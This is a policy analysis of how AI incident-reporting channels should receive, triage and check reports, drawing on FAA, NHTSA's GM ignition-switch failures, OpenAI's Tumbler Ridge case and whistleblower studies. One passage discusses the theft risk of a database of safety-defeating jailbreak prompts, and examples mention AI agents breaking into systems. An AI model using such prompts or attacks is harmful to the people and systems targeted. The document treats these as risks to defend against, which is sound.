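The FAA runs at least eight separate voluntary programmes for people who work in aviation. Wei and Heim list dispatchers, air traffic controllers, pilots, flight attendants, technicians, airport employees and the FAA's own staff among the users. With separate programmes, the FAA can ask each group about what that group sees. For example, a technician may know that a part was worn, while the pilot knows only that a warning light came on.

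Other fields have divided their channels too. The International Atomic Energy Agency has separate reporting systems for nuclear power plants, research reactors and plants that process nuclear fuel. Reports of pesticide poisoning in the United States come from farm workers, doctors, hospitals, laboratories and poison control centres, among others. The US Food and Drug Administration's MedWatch instead has one main system with different forms for different groups. A single channel can therefore ask each group suitable questions without making anyone search for the right office.

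The best numbers on combining several sources come from a 2015 study of wildlife strikes by Richard Dolbeer, a scientist at the US Department of Agriculture. He estimated that the FAA received reports of 91% of the strikes he examined. Most of the reports came from one system, but at least ten other sources contributed, including the air traffic staff's reports described earlier.

*Managing the Risks* (Mendonca, Keller and Wang, 2017) specifies that the 91% covers only commercial aircraft at airports certified for passenger service. Dolbeer's estimate for all civil aviation was 47%, according to the trade publication AIN (2015). Private pilots can send reports to the same database, so having a good central one doesn't guarantee that people will use it. Large airports and airlines have staff whose job includes finding dead birds on runways and filing reports, but a private pilot at a small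 airfield may have nobody to do this.

The study also can't show how many reports the FAA would have lost with only one entry point. Some people who used the smaller systems might have used the main form instead. Mendonca and colleagues also attribute improvements in reporting to several efforts by the FAA and its partners between 2009 and 2013, so the number of entry points was not the only factor.

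Still, AIN reports that Dolbeer found the coverage good enough to track national trends and concluded that the FAA didn't need to make reporting mandatory. That conclusion doesn't carry over easily to AI. A sample of bird strikes can show that strikes are increasing even if many go unreported, but a regulator trying to stop the next attack by an AI agent needs the particular report that describes it.

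The FAA now has a way to collect reports from many places in one database. The database accepts reports from other organisations' internal reporting software, so an airline employee can report to the airline, and the airline's system can forward the report. The database can also automatically e-mail an airport, airline or engine manufacturer when a relevant report arrives. AI developers could connect their user reporting forms to a regulator's database in the same way. But if a developer chose which reports to send, the regulator would still depend on the developer's judgement, so the connection would have to send all reports of an agreed kind.

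### Overload, capture and theft

Wei and Heim warn that a reporting system can receive more reports than its staff can use, especially if it attracts ordinary product complaints. If one office received every complaint about a chatbot, a hospital's report of a dangerous answer might wait behind thousands of messages from people who found the chatbot rude. Separate channels would prevent that, but so would a single form that feeds separate queues. Overload is therefore a stronger argument against having one small team read every report than against having a single place to submit them.

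A single office that makes all the decisions is at risk of capture, which means coming to serve the interests of the industry it regulates. Wei and Heim note that the FAA's voluntary programmes depend on close cooperation with airlines, and that a similar relationship in AI could raise concerns about capture. A regulator may also have reason to discourage reports that would make it look as though it had failed. If that regulator is the only body with the power to act, someone whose report it ignores has nowhere else to take it.

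A second office helps only if it faces different pressures from the first. Illinois has some of this protection because developers will have to send incident reports to both its emergency agency and its Attorney General. Two offices that answered to the same minister and relied on the same developer for technical advice would offer much less protection.

The risk of theft is mainly an argument against keeping all reports in one place. The FAA can publish its wildlife strike database because nobody can use those records to bring down an aircraft. A database of prompts that defeat the safety measures of every major model, with notes on which prompts still work, would be worth stealing. Wei and Heim describe a general conflict between the risks of sharing information about security weaknesses and the need to share information about safety hazards so that people can learn from them.

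A central database could reduce this risk by leaving out the exact prompt. If it recorded the model, the type of flaw, the date and the harm, analysts could still count similar reports and notice that two developers had the same problem. The developer and whoever was checking the report could keep the prompt. Checking would take longer, since a new investigator would have to request the prompt, but anyone who broke into the database would get no working instructions.

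### What a second reader changes

The choice between one decision-maker and several also affects which mistakes a channel makes. *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1985) compares two kinds of organisation that accept or reject investment projects. In a "polyarchy", any of several units can accept a project alone, while in a "hierarchy", a lower unit and then a higher one must both approve it. The same mathematics applies if the units are intake staff and accepting a project means escalating a report.

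Suppose two readers each miss 30% of serious reports and escalate 10% of baseless ones, and their mistakes are independent. If either reader can escalate a report, the channel misses a serious one only when both readers miss it, which happens 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of the time. The channel rejects a baseless report only when both readers reject it, so 1 − (0.9 × 0.9) = 19% of baseless reports get through.

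If both readers must agree, 49% of serious reports (0.7 × 0.7) and 1% of baseless ones (0.1 × 0.1) get through.

The table applies these rates to the invented channel introduced earlier, which receives 1,000 reports a month, 20 of them serious and 980 baseless. The last row adds an arrangement with three readers, where two votes are enough to escalate a report. The final column assumes that nobody reads a report once its outcome is certain.

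| Rule for escalating | Serious reports missed | Baseless reports passed | Missed, out of 20 | False alarms, out of 980 | Readings needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reader decides | 30% | 10% | 6 | 98 | 1,000 |
| Either of two readers | 9% | 19% | 1.8 | 186 | 1,888 |
| Both of two readers | 51% | 1% | 10.2 | 10 | 1,112 |
| At least two of three readers | 21.6% | 2.8% | 4.3 | 27 | 2,185 |

The two rules for a pair of readers differ only in what happens when the readers disagree. In this example, they disagree about 8.4 serious reports and 176.4 baseless ones, a ratio of 1 to 21. Letting either reader escalate is therefore better if missing one serious report is worse than investigating 21 false alarms. It probably is for reports that a model is helping people make weapons, but probably not for complaints about minor mistakes in a travel app. A channel could use a different rule for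 each kind of report.

The three-reader rule makes fewer mistakes of both kinds than a single reader because the extra readings provide more information, but it requires more than twice as much reading. *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (1988), a later paper by the same two economists, mentions the hours that group decisions take and the delays in reaching agreement. A channel that receives reports of attacks in progress may not have time for a vote.

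All these figures assume that the two readers make mistakes independently. If both always made the same mistakes, the second would add nothing, and the channel would miss 30% and pass 10% under any of these rules. Something in between is more likely. Suppose 15% of serious reports leave out the model version, so that no reader can recognise them as serious, and each reader misses another 15% by chance. Each reader still misses 30% in total, but a channel in which either can escalate misses 17.6% instead of 9%. In this case, a form that asks for the model version would help more than another reader. Readers can also influence each other's verdicts, which makes their mistakes even less independent.

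Readers may also change their standards once they know how the channel works. In Sah and Stiglitz's model, units that can accept a project alone set a higher bar than units in a hierarchy, because nobody will recheck what they accept and because another unit has already rejected some of the projects they see. In a hierarchy, the lower unit can be more lenient because the higher one will look again. An intake office might likewise become more sceptical of a report if it suspects that another office has already turned it down. The real difference between the two rules could then be smaller than the table suggests.

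In the model, when one firm in the polyarchy rejects a project, the project automatically goes to the other firm. But a person whose report an office has closed has to find another office and file again, and many will give up. If only one in ten tries a second office, the share of serious reports missed falls from 30% to about 28%, rather than to the 9% it would reach if everyone did.

Several unconnected channels therefore give reporters little of the benefit of a second reader. Reporters get much more of it from a single form that sends each report to two offices, either of which can act.

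### Is duplication a waste?

The political scientist Martin Landau argued in his 1969 article *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap* against treating overlapping government offices as waste, as governments often do. He pointed out that engineers deliberately duplicate important parts because this can make a system more reliable than any of its parts. If each of a car's two brake circuits fails once in 1,000 journeys, and the failures are independent, both will fail on the same journey only once in a million. Landau saw the same principle in the separate branches of American government and the division of power between the federal government and the states.

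His argument is strongest for receiving reports. A second mailbox that gets a copy of every message takes little effort to set up, and it helps if a spam filter catches a report or someone forgets to check the first inbox. If OpenAI's notice about the Medicare portal had gone to the Australian Signals Directorate as well as to Services Australia, the directorate might have seen it days earlier.

The case for several offices is weaker when it comes to deciding what to do about a report. A second office with the power to escalate reduces missed reports but adds false alarms that somebody has to investigate. It also needs its own experts. Few people can examine how an advanced model behaves, so two offices might each have too few to check anything properly.

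Duplication can also blur responsibility. If two offices have the same report, each may assume that the other is dealing with it, and after a disaster each can blame the other. One solution is to put a single agency in charge. The national response team for oil spills includes 15 federal departments and agencies, according to the Congressional Research Service, but one lead agency directs the response to each spill.

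A government could do something similar for AI by sending each report to two offices and making one responsible for the case. That office would have to act on the report or explain why it was closing the case. The other office could reopen the case if it disagreed.

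## How do intake staff decide which reports matter?

Someone at each office that receives a report has to open it and decide whether it deserves more attention. Rules guide only part of that decision, and staff use their own discretion for the rest.

### Where the rules run out

Laws on AI incidents use words that two careful readers could apply differently. The EU AI Act covers "serious harm to a person's health". Suppose the man on warfarin had taken the ibuprofen and had a nosebleed that lasted three hours. A doctor might call that serious because bleeding is dangerous for someone on blood thinners, while a lawyer might disagree because the man went to work the next day. The Act also requires providers of high-risk systems to report once they have established a causal link between the system and the harm, or the "reasonable likelihood" of one, but it doesn't define how likely that is.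 California's 24-hour rule depends on whether a danger is "imminent". Wei and Heim found no agreed definition even of an AI "incident" as of July 2025.

Lawmakers can have good reasons to use vague words. A rule that counted only harm leading to a night in hospital would be easy to apply, but it would leave out someone who died at home.

Staff have to use more judgment when a report is incomplete. If a parent writes only that a chatbot told her son to do something dangerous, she could mean that he tried to repair a toaster or that he attempted suicide. Staff can write back to her, guess, or close the report. Writing back is usually best, but it takes the most time, and staff with hundreds of reports can't do it for everyone.

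In his 1980 book *Street-Level Bureaucracy*, the political scientist Michael Lipsky described how people cope with this kind of job. He wrote about police officers, teachers, social workers and others who deal directly with the public, have a lot of discretion and never have enough time for everybody. They ration their effort through routines, such as sorting people into types, making them wait or fill in another form, and favouring cases likely to turn out well, which Lipsky called "creaming". He argued that these routines become the policy in practice, whatever the official policy is.

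Suppose an AI office tells its staff to review every report. One staff member notices that reports without a model version take an hour to review and usually can't be resolved, so she starts closing them to spend the time on reports she can resolve. The office now has a policy of rejecting people who don't know which model they used, though nobody chose it. Those people include the man with the health app and probably most ordinary users.

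Lipsky was writing mainly about staff who meet the people they serve. Intake staff may find rationing even easier, since the person who sent a report isn't there to insist on an answer. Hiring more intake staff may not end the shortage. Lipsky thought that demand for a public service tends to grow with supply, and a channel known for quick, useful answers would probably attract more reports.

### Why most flagged reports turn out to be nothing

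Serious reports are also hard to find because they are rare. Suppose a channel receives 10,000 reports, of which 50 are serious. A screener reads them all, catches 90% of the serious ones and wrongly flags 5% of the rest:

- serious reports flagged: 0.90 × 50 = 45
- other reports flagged: 0.05 × 9,950 = 497.5

The screener therefore flags about 542 reports, of which only 45, or 8%, are serious. She makes few mistakes, but there are 199 other reports for every serious one, so even a small error rate produces many false alarms. Statisticians call the share of serious cases in the whole group the "base rate", and here it is only 0.5%.

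If investigators have time for only 200 of the 542 flagged reports and choose them at random, they will find about 17 of the 45 serious ones (200 ÷ 542 × 45). Nobody will investigate the other 28, though the screener flagged them correctly. Together with the five serious reports she closed, the channel misses 33.

The table shows what different improvements would achieve.

| Change | Reports flagged | Serious ones among them | Reports investigated | Serious reports found, out of 50 |
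|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 542 | 45 | 200 | 17 |
| The screener catches every serious report | 547 | 50 | 200 | 18 |
| Investigators have time for twice as many | 542 | 45 | 400 | 33 |
| Investigators rank the flagged reports, and 80% of the serious ones land in the top 200 | 542 | 45 | 200 | 36 |
| The screener wrongly flags 2% instead of 5% | 244 | 45 | 200 | 37 |
| The screener wrongly flags only 1%, but catches only 70% of the serious ones | 134 | 35 | 134 | 35 |

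If the screener caught every serious report at the first reading, investigators would find only one more, because they already have more flagged reports than they can handle. A stricter screener, who closes 15 of the 50 serious reports instead of five, would roughly double the number found. But if the channel had enough investigators for all 542 reports, they would find more serious reports with the original screener, 45 instead of 35.

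Ranking reports helps slightly more than doubling the number of investigations, and it may be cheaper. More detailed reports would help staff rank them, as would a way to see whether other people had reported the same thing. AI could also do some of the ranking, though that would create other problems.

Managers could easily reward the wrong behavior if they judge screeners by overall accuracy. Someone who closed every report unread would be correct on 99.5% of them, compared with 95% for the original screener.

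The feedback screeners get also pushes them to close more reports. An investigator who works through the flagged reports finds nothing serious in 11 out of 12, and the screener is likely to hear about it. But the screener probably won't hear about a serious report she closed unless a disaster follows or somebody rechecks a sample of closed reports.

### One reader for 330 complaints a day

A US car safety office has worked under similar pressures. In February 2014 General Motors (GM) began recalling cars whose ignition switch could slip out of the "run" position, which shut down the engine and disabled the power steering, power brakes and air bags. GM eventually recalled 8.7 million of these cars in the United States, and by June 2015 its compensation fund had approved claims for 114 deaths.

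The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) had been receiving complaints about the switch since 2003. The Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Inadequate Data and Analysis Undermine NHTSA's Efforts* (2015), an audit of NHTSA's defects office, describes how staff handled these complaints.

The defects office received nearly 78,000 complaints in 2014, or about 330 per working day. One employee read all of them first, and he spent roughly half of each day on other duties. If he worked eight-hour days, he had about 44 seconds for each complaint. He passed about 10% to eight "advanced screeners", and the office had no assurance that anyone would look at the other 90% again.

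The screener estimated that 50% to 75% of the complaints named the wrong part of the car, and that about 25% didn't contain enough information to tell whether there was a safety problem. The office had no formal guidance for this first reading, so he relied on experience and informal rules. He sent on most complaints about seat belts and about air bags that hadn't deployed. He gave priority to dangers that arose suddenly and lower priority to engine trouble.

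These are the kind of routines Lipsky described, and most were sensible. But a driver whose ignition switch had slipped might well report a stalling engine. Between a change of procedure in 2013 and the recall, 926 complaints arrived about the models GM recalled, and the first screener forwarded only 27, or 3%. He may have forwarded so few partly because he gave engine trouble low priority, although the auditors do not make that connection.

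The advanced screeners had more time but often lacked the knowledge they needed. Three who dealt with air bags had no training in them. The office had hired one screener, who had no engineering or automotive background, to review child seats, then moved that person to air bags in 2008. Staff did not thoroughly understand when the air bags in these cars were supposed to deploy, so they didn't see that a switch in the wrong position could explain why the bags had failed.

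The defects office had several chances to make the connection.

| When | What reached NHTSA | What staff did with it |
|---|---|---|
| September 2003 | A driver reported that her or his knee had hit the keys and shut off the engine three times, twice at 65 miles per hour | Contractors filed it under "Unknown or Other" and headlight switches |
| 2007 | A Wisconsin state trooper's report on a fatal crash linked the switch to the air bags | Two employees reviewed the file, and neither recorded the link |
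| April 2007 | NHTSA's own crash investigators suggested the same link | The crash investigators say they submitted their report; the defects office says its staff did not review it |
| November 2007 | A screener's proposal to investigate the air bags cited 4 deaths, 11 injuries and 29 crashes | A panel declined without recording why and asked for monitoring, which lapsed after the screener left in 2008 |
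| February 2010 | The findings of another crash investigation | Two employees read them, and neither reported the results |
| 2012–2013 | 13 field reports from GM that may have concerned the switch | Software couldn't read GM's new file format, and staff reviewed only one before the recall |

The trooper, who was trying to explain one crash, found the pattern by searching NHTSA's public website, which listed five complaints about ignition switches turning off in moving cars of the same model. NHTSA staff, who received hundreds of complaints a day, had not noticed it.

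The link looks more obvious in hindsight than it was at the time. Over eleven years, the office received 9,266 complaints about the recalled vehicles; 72 mentioned an injury and three mentioned a death. In 2007 an air bag investigator argued against opening a case because, by his analysis, these cars had about the same rate of air bag complaints as similar models. He was wrong, but he had based his argument on evidence. The inspector general also did not assess whether GM had told NHTSA everything it knew.

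### Learning what the boss will accept

The panel's decisions affected reports that it never saw, because screeners tried to predict what it would approve. One told the auditors that he judged the office's "appetite" by "gut feeling". Another proposed only the investigations most likely to succeed, to avoid wasting work. A third had evidence of a defect that made a car's hood fly open on the road, but he proposed nothing because earlier proposals about hood latches had been unsuccessful. This resembles creaming, because the screeners chose cases that their managers would probably take.

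The screeners also had to guess how much evidence they needed. NHTSA's lawyers said the agency could force a recall by showing that a defect was severe and either showing that it was frequent or identifying its cause. The screeners' division chief wanted all three before anyone proposed an investigation, but the office's director thought the cause was unnecessary. A screener who followed the division chief would spend weeks on engineering questions that the law did not require anyone to answer at that stage.

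Managers had some reason to be selective. One feared that the office would lose credibility with manufacturers if it kept opening investigations that did not lead to recalls. About 70% of the investigations in 2011 and 2012 did lead to recalls, so the office raised few false alarms. But an office can reach a high rate by investigating only the clearest cases, and the rate does not measure how many serious cases it missed.

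### What NHTSA corrected

NHTSA agreed to all 17 of the inspector general's recommendations and had completed 12 by November 2016, according to a letter to the US Senate from the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General (2016). The complaint website now had instructions on what to include and let people attach up to five documents. Screeners met their supervisors every two weeks. If investigators hadn't decided on a proposal within six weeks, it automatically went on the panel's agenda. When someone monitoring a problem left, the division chief had to reassign the task, which would have prevented one of the lapses in the GM case. But quality control for reading consumer complaints was still only a proposal.

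The inspector general later reported in *NHTSA Has Not Fully Established and Applied Its Risk-Based Process* (2023) that staff in the divisions that handle defects, trends and recalls had grown from 54 in 2016 to 88 in 2021. In 2019 the office judged that 32,482 of its 75,267 complaints, or 43%, needed further substantive review. That figure may not measure quite the same thing as the 10% in the earlier audit, but it suggests that far more complaints were getting further review.

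The delay seems to have moved to a later stage. Screeners were supposed to give each possible defect they identified a priority score, but 41% of the 182 under review in September 2021 had none, including some that involved fires and fuel leaks. The auditors followed ten defects with the highest scores and found that the office was still reviewing five of them more than eight months later. The extra staff did not lead to more investigations either. The office opened an average of 18 preliminary investigations a year from 2015 to 2017 and 17 a year from 2018 to 2021.

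Counting investigations slightly understates NHTSA's work, because manufacturers often recall cars after informal talks with the office, before it opens a case. But the figures still complicate the earlier calculation, in which doubling the number of investigations nearly doubled the number of serious reports found. Adding staff helps only if they do the work that was causing the delay.

AI offices can learn from NHTSA's experience with overload, but its practice of waiting for a trend would suit them badly. NHTSA screeners closed several air bag complaints because they saw "no actionable trend". Waiting makes some sense when a car stays on the road for ten years and each defect shows up in one vehicle at a time. But a developer may replace an AI model within months, and until then the same fault can reach all of the model's users. By the time a trend appeared, investigators might no longer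 have the model to test.

### OpenAI and the Tumbler Ridge account

Staff with more time per case can still disagree about the threshold for escalation. In June 2025 OpenAI's automated systems flagged a ChatGPT account whose user had described scenes of gun violence over several days. Nobody outside the company had reported the account, but the staff who reviewed it had to decide whether to escalate it, much as intake staff do with reports.

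Financial Express' *The chatbot killer*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that about a dozen OpenAI employees examined the user's messages and some wanted to alert the Canadian police. Company leaders decided against it, and OpenAI banned the account. Police say that on 10 February 2026 the user, by then 18, killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia.

The Journal relied on anonymous sources for its account of the staff debate. But The Independent's *ChatGPT-maker OpenAI considered alerting Canadian police about school shooting suspect months ago* reports that OpenAI has confirmed it considered telling the police. Castanet's *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT activity raised alarm bells at OpenAI* reports that the police confirmed the company contacted them after the shootings.

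OpenAI's threshold for a referral was an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others, and the company said it had found no credible or imminent planning. The attack came more than seven months later. On an ordinary reading of "imminent", OpenAI may have applied its rule correctly and still failed to refer a case that mattered. If so, better-trained reviewers would not have helped, because the rule excluded people who were dangerous but not about to act.

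The company justified its high threshold by saying it had to weigh the possible violence against users' privacy and the distress that a police visit can cause when the evidence is weak. The base-rate problem applies here too, since presumably very few people who describe a shooting to a chatbot go on to commit one. A lower threshold would therefore send police to many people who planned nothing.

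OpenAI has since lowered its threshold. In a letter to Canadian ministers on 26 February, quoted in Global News' *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter would be flagged to police today*, the company called the new threshold "more flexible". It covers users who never mention the target, means or timing of the violence they are planning. OpenAI said it would have referred the June account under this threshold. Mental health and behavioural professionals now help review difficult cases, according to BetaKit's *Evan Solomon will meet Sam Altman as OpenAI faces pressure*. Jones and Acharya (2026), in *OpenAI outlines steps to boost safety measures*, report that OpenAI also promised to periodically reassess the thresholds its automated systems use.

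OpenAI wrote on 26 February that it had improved its criteria "several months ago", which would be before the shooting, but it didn't give a date when Global News asked. The company may therefore have had a rule that covered the June account while that case remained closed. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, said in March that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had agreed to review earlier cases under the new standard, though OpenAI did not specifically confirm this to BetaKit (*OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting*). Any channel that lowers its threshold needs to consider its closed cases, because the reports most likely to meet the new standard are the ones that staff recently decided to close.

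Nobody can say whether a referral would have prevented the attack. According to Jones and Acharya, police already knew of the user's mental health problems and had taken guns from the home and later returned them. Outsiders also can't judge how close the messages came to the threshold without reading them. British Columbia's attorney general said in September that OpenAI had refused to share the chat history with the province, which is now suing the company in California (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). OpenAI has also lost a bid to keep the logs secret (Global News, *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT logs secret*).

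### Checklists

A checklist can guide how intake staff use their discretion, but it can't remove that discretion. With a checklist, staff ask the same questions of every report, even when they are tired. New staff can learn it quickly, and a supervisor can see which questions they skipped. It works only if people fill it in properly, and the 2023 audit of NHTSA found that some investigators had not.

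A checklist can also fail when everyone follows it, because its designers could include only the harms they knew about. Suppose a developer's intake staff use a checklist to see whether a chatbot produced hate speech, revealed personal data or explained how to make a weapon. A mother reports that her son has spent six weeks talking to a chatbot that agrees he is being followed. Her report describes none of the listed harms, so the reader closes it. Other readers with the same list close the next forty like it. Readers relying on their own judgement would have been less consistent, but one of them might have escalated one of these reports.

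The list could end with a question about whether anything in the report worries the reader for a reason not covered above. Reports marked "yes" would go to a colleague with time to think about them, who could also use the answers to update the list. But readers will stop ticking that box if nobody acts on their answers, just as NHTSA's screener stopped proposing investigations of hood latches.

### Severity grids

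A severity grid combines how bad a harm is with how often it happens. It lets a manager compare reports that different people have rated, and it makes readers consider severity and frequency separately. NHTSA's grid produces a score of red, yellow or green.

Grids that score reports by severity and frequency tend to underrate new dangers, since the first report of anything has a low frequency. If staff rate each factor from 1 to 5 and multiply the two, the first report of an AI agent breaking into a hospital's computers (5 × 1) gets the same score as a stream of complaints about a chatbot's rudeness (1 × 5). Staff can avoid this by escalating any report with the highest severity rating, however rare the problem is.

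People who know which words raise a score may also avoid them. NHTSA staff told the auditors that some car manufacturers wrote "strange odor" in their reports instead of "fire".

A score also has to have consequences. In 2016 the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General closed its recommendation on guidance for opening investigations, partly because NHTSA had set criteria for when it must investigate a problem. By 2023 the auditors had found that NHTSA's procedure did not require an investigation even for a red score. There is a case for leaving managers some choice, because someone who has read only a few lines of text may give a red score by mistake.

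### Written reasons

If screeners have to write down why they closed a report, they may notice when they don't have a good reason. Supervisors can use the written reasons to correct mistakes, and screeners can learn what their managers consider important instead of guessing. Written reasons also let staff find old cases when a threshold changes. For example, if OpenAI recorded that it closed a case because the danger wasn't imminent, staff could search for every case closed for that reason.

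In 2013, NHTSA began requiring its advanced screeners to note the reasons for their decisions. The inspector general checked the complaints that arrived in the last quarter of that year and found no justification for about 57% of those that screeners had decided not to pursue. An internal audit found that roughly half of the notes were wrong or lacked critical information. Screeners said the notes took too much time. The first reader set aside roughly 300 complaints a day, so writing notes on them would have taken him about five hours a day, even at one minute each.

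Busy staff who must give a reason for every decision may fall back on stock phrases such as "No actionable trend indicated", which fits almost any single complaint. A channel could require a full explanation only for reports that allege severe harm and let staff close the rest with a code. It could also require each explanation to mention a fact from the report, which would make stock phrases harder to reuse.

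### Rotation of staff

Rotating staff between the companies or subjects they cover can stop them from growing too close to those firms. It also means that if one person has rejected the same complaint many times, someone else will read it next time. Closeness may be a problem at NHTSA's defects office, which has organised its investigators by manufacturer since 2016. Staff and managers there told the auditors that one reason they missed deadlines was that they gave priority to cooperative relationships with manufacturers.

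Under the old arrangement by vehicle system, staff could also miss problems that involved more than one system. One of the two people who read the crash findings in 2010 said he would have noted only problems with engines, power trains and speed control, his own area. Someone responsible for all of GM's cars might have had a better chance of connecting an ignition switch with an air bag.

Rotating staff loses knowledge, and the GM case has two examples of such a loss. The screener who moved from child seats to air bags brought a fresh perspective but had no training. When the screener who was monitoring the air bag problem left the agency, nobody took over. The loss would be greater at AI offices, which have so few experts to draw on that someone who has spent a year learning about a developer's systems is hard to replace. An office could rotate one member of a pair at a time, so that someone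 who knows the open cases always stays.

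## What does anonymity do to reporting and to checking?

A channel's rules on anonymity affect both how many reports arrive and how many of them staff can check. People may have good reasons not to give their names, but the simplest way to fill gaps in a report is to ask the person who sent it.

### Open, confidential and anonymous reports

Wei and Heim call a report open if everyone who receives it knows who sent it, confidential if only a few trusted people know, and anonymous if only the reporter knows.

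Suppose an engineer knows that a vice-president released a model despite bad results on drug interactions, and she reports this to a regulator. If her report is open, the vice-president may see her name on it. If it is confidential, a case officer has her name and telephone number, but the company learns only what she alleged. She then depends on the officer's discretion and the security of the regulator's computers. If her report is anonymous, the regulator doesn't have her name and so can't leak it.

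Fear of reprisal keeps many people silent, and it can also affect what others report. Wei and Heim cite research in which a lack of confidentiality skewed the types of incidents people reported. An engineer might be willing to sign a report about a faulty monitoring tool but not one about her manager's decision. The same fears can affect reporting through a company's internal channel if the law requires the company to pass reports to the government with names attached.

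However, anonymity makes checking harder. Wei and Heim warn that anonymous reports may be less reliable and can make follow-up investigations difficult or impossible. Staff can't ask for missing details, and they can't tell whether five anonymous reports about the same release came from five people or one.

These effects can cancel out, as an invented example shows. Suppose 100 employees each know of a different serious problem, and any report they make is true. If a channel requires names, 10 of them report, and staff can confirm 8 of the reports. If it accepts unsigned letters, 24 report, but staff can confirm only a third of the reports, which is also 8.

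Whether reports should be anonymous, confidential or open depends on who is reporting and why. Wei and Heim think anonymity can be warranted in systems meant to hold companies to account, when reporters aren't responsible for the incident. Employees who may share the blame can report confidentially or openly to a system meant for learning, but they need assurances that it won't be used to punish them. NASA gives aviation workers one such assurance by removing their identities from the reports it receives. When the law requires a company to report, the system is usually open or confidential, because a regulator can't enforce the requirement without knowing who has reported.

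### Asking questions without learning the name

A two-way anonymous inbox partly makes up for not having the reporter's name, because staff can still ask the reporter questions. Typically, the reporter submits a report on a website and receives a case number and password. Staff post questions in the inbox, and the reporter logs in later to answer them. The European Commission runs an inbox like this for users of the AI Office's whistleblower tool.

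In the invented example, suppose half of the 24 anonymous reporters log in again and answer questions, and staff can confirm 80% of those reporters' reports, the same share as with named reporters. Staff would then confirm about 10 of those 12 reports and 4 of the other 12, or about 14 in total instead of 8. The improvement depends on people logging in again. Staff can't telephone someone who has stopped checking the inbox, even if the danger is urgent.

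California's SB 53 seems to require the largest AI companies to have a way to contact people who report anonymously through internal channels, because the companies must send them monthly updates.

Even when an inbox hides the reporter's name, the contents of the report may show that only a few people could have written it. Suppose 40 people at the developer could open the drug-interaction results, and nine of them attended the meeting where the vice-president approved the release. If the engineer describes only the results, she is one of 40 possible sources. If she describes the meeting, she is one of nine. If she then answers a question about what the vice-president told her and two colleagues afterwards, she is one of three. Each detail makes her report easier to check but also makes her easier to identify. Her colleagues bear some of the risk too, because the company may suspect the wrong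 person.

This happened to Reality Winner, a contractor for the US National Security Agency who anonymously sent a classified document to the news site The Intercept in 2017. According to the FBI's affidavit in her case, an internal audit found that six people had printed the document. Winner's was the only one of their work computers that showed e-mail contact with the news site.

Officials can also expose a reporter by how they check a report. If a regulator asks the developer for the minutes of that one meeting, the vice-president will know that someone who attended has talked. The regulator could instead ask for the minutes of every release decision that year, which would give its staff more to read but reveal much less. Staff could also ask the engineer through the inbox which details are safe to repeat, since she knows better than they do who else was in the room.

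### Thirty famous whistleblowers

The best evidence on what happens to people who report comes from other industries. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examines 30 cases drawn at random from two public lists of notable whistleblowers. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and span 15 industries, and nearly three-quarters took place in the United States. At least 90% of the whistleblowers were insiders.

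| What happened | Share of the 30 cases |
|---|---|
| The whistleblower met retaliation | 57–67% |
| The whistleblower unjustly lost their job | 20–30% |
| The whistleblower received death threats | 13–23% |
| Reporting harmed the whistleblower's career | 43–57% |
| Reporting helped the whistleblower's career | 17–30% |
| The whistleblower sought anonymity | 13% |
| The first tip went outside the organisation | 50% |
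| The last tip went outside the organisation | At least 83% |

The ranges reflect missing information. Beri and Baker found retaliation in 17 cases and could not rule it out in three more, which gives 57% to 67%.

Only four of the whistleblowers sought anonymity. All four got it at first, but two, Winner and the army analyst Chelsea Manning, later lost it. Four cases are too few to estimate how often anonymity fails.

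Beri and Baker caution that their sample contains only successful whistleblowers and is biased towards famous ones. Only 13% of the sample sought anonymity, but they believe the share among whistleblowers in general is higher, because a case with a known hero makes a better news story and is more likely to end up on a list. They also suspect that stress kept some people from thinking through how to protect themselves.

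The same selection probably affects the other figures. Retaliation can make a case famous, so less famous whistleblowers may suffer it less often. The move from internal to external tips may also look stronger than it is. If an employee tells a manager about a danger and the manager fixes it, the employee is unlikely to appear on a list of notable whistleblowers. Beri and Baker cite an earlier study that found the same move, so it is probably real, even if it is smaller than it looks.

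Fear of retaliation was a deterrent in at least 43% of the cases, and doubt that anyone would act on the report was one in at least 40%. Anonymity can reduce only the fear, and it may add to the doubt, because a person who sends an unsigned letter cannot find out whether anyone read it.

Beri and Baker recommend a dedicated office for AI whistleblowers with enough staff and money to process tips well, since people who see true tips ignored will stop sending them. They cite criticism that the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has only 30 to 50 employees to sift its tips. The SEC received about 24,980 tips in the 2024 financial year, which would be roughly 500 to 830 per employee. That is far fewer than the 330 complaints a day that one NHTSA employee read, but a tip about fraud can take weeks to check. Their recommendation doesn't come from the 30 cases, because they studied what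 makes people send tips, not how offices handle them.

They also suggest letting people report anonymously through a lawyer. The office could then put its questions to the lawyer, who knows the reporter's name and can warn them which answers would reveal their identity. Few employees could easily afford this unless someone else paid. Another suggestion is an advice service to help people work out whether they have reasonable cause to suspect a breach. This might also improve the tips, because an adviser could tell an anonymous reporter what to include in the only message they ever send.

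Some of these ideas may be harder to apply in AI. Beri and Baker describe the industry as tight-knit, so reporters may lose friends as well as jobs. In such a small field, colleagues may also recognise an anonymous reporter from how the report describes a technical problem.

### Nearly two million hotline reports

*Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (Stubben and Welch, 2020) uses records of nearly two million internal reports from NAVEX Global, a company that runs hotlines for other firms. The reports came from more than 1,000 companies listed on US stock exchanges. To protect the people involved, NAVEX did not share names or the text that reporters wrote.

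The researchers measured how many reports each company received, how much information the reports contained and how often managers opened them. About 55% of the reports concerned personnel matters such as harassment and discrimination. Another 16% concerned business integrity, such as bribery or falsified records, and 8% concerned workplace safety.

Stubben and Welch found that companies with more reports later faced fewer and smaller government fines and material lawsuits. This suggests that a large number of reports is more a sign that employees tell managers about problems early enough to fix them than a sign that the company has many problems.

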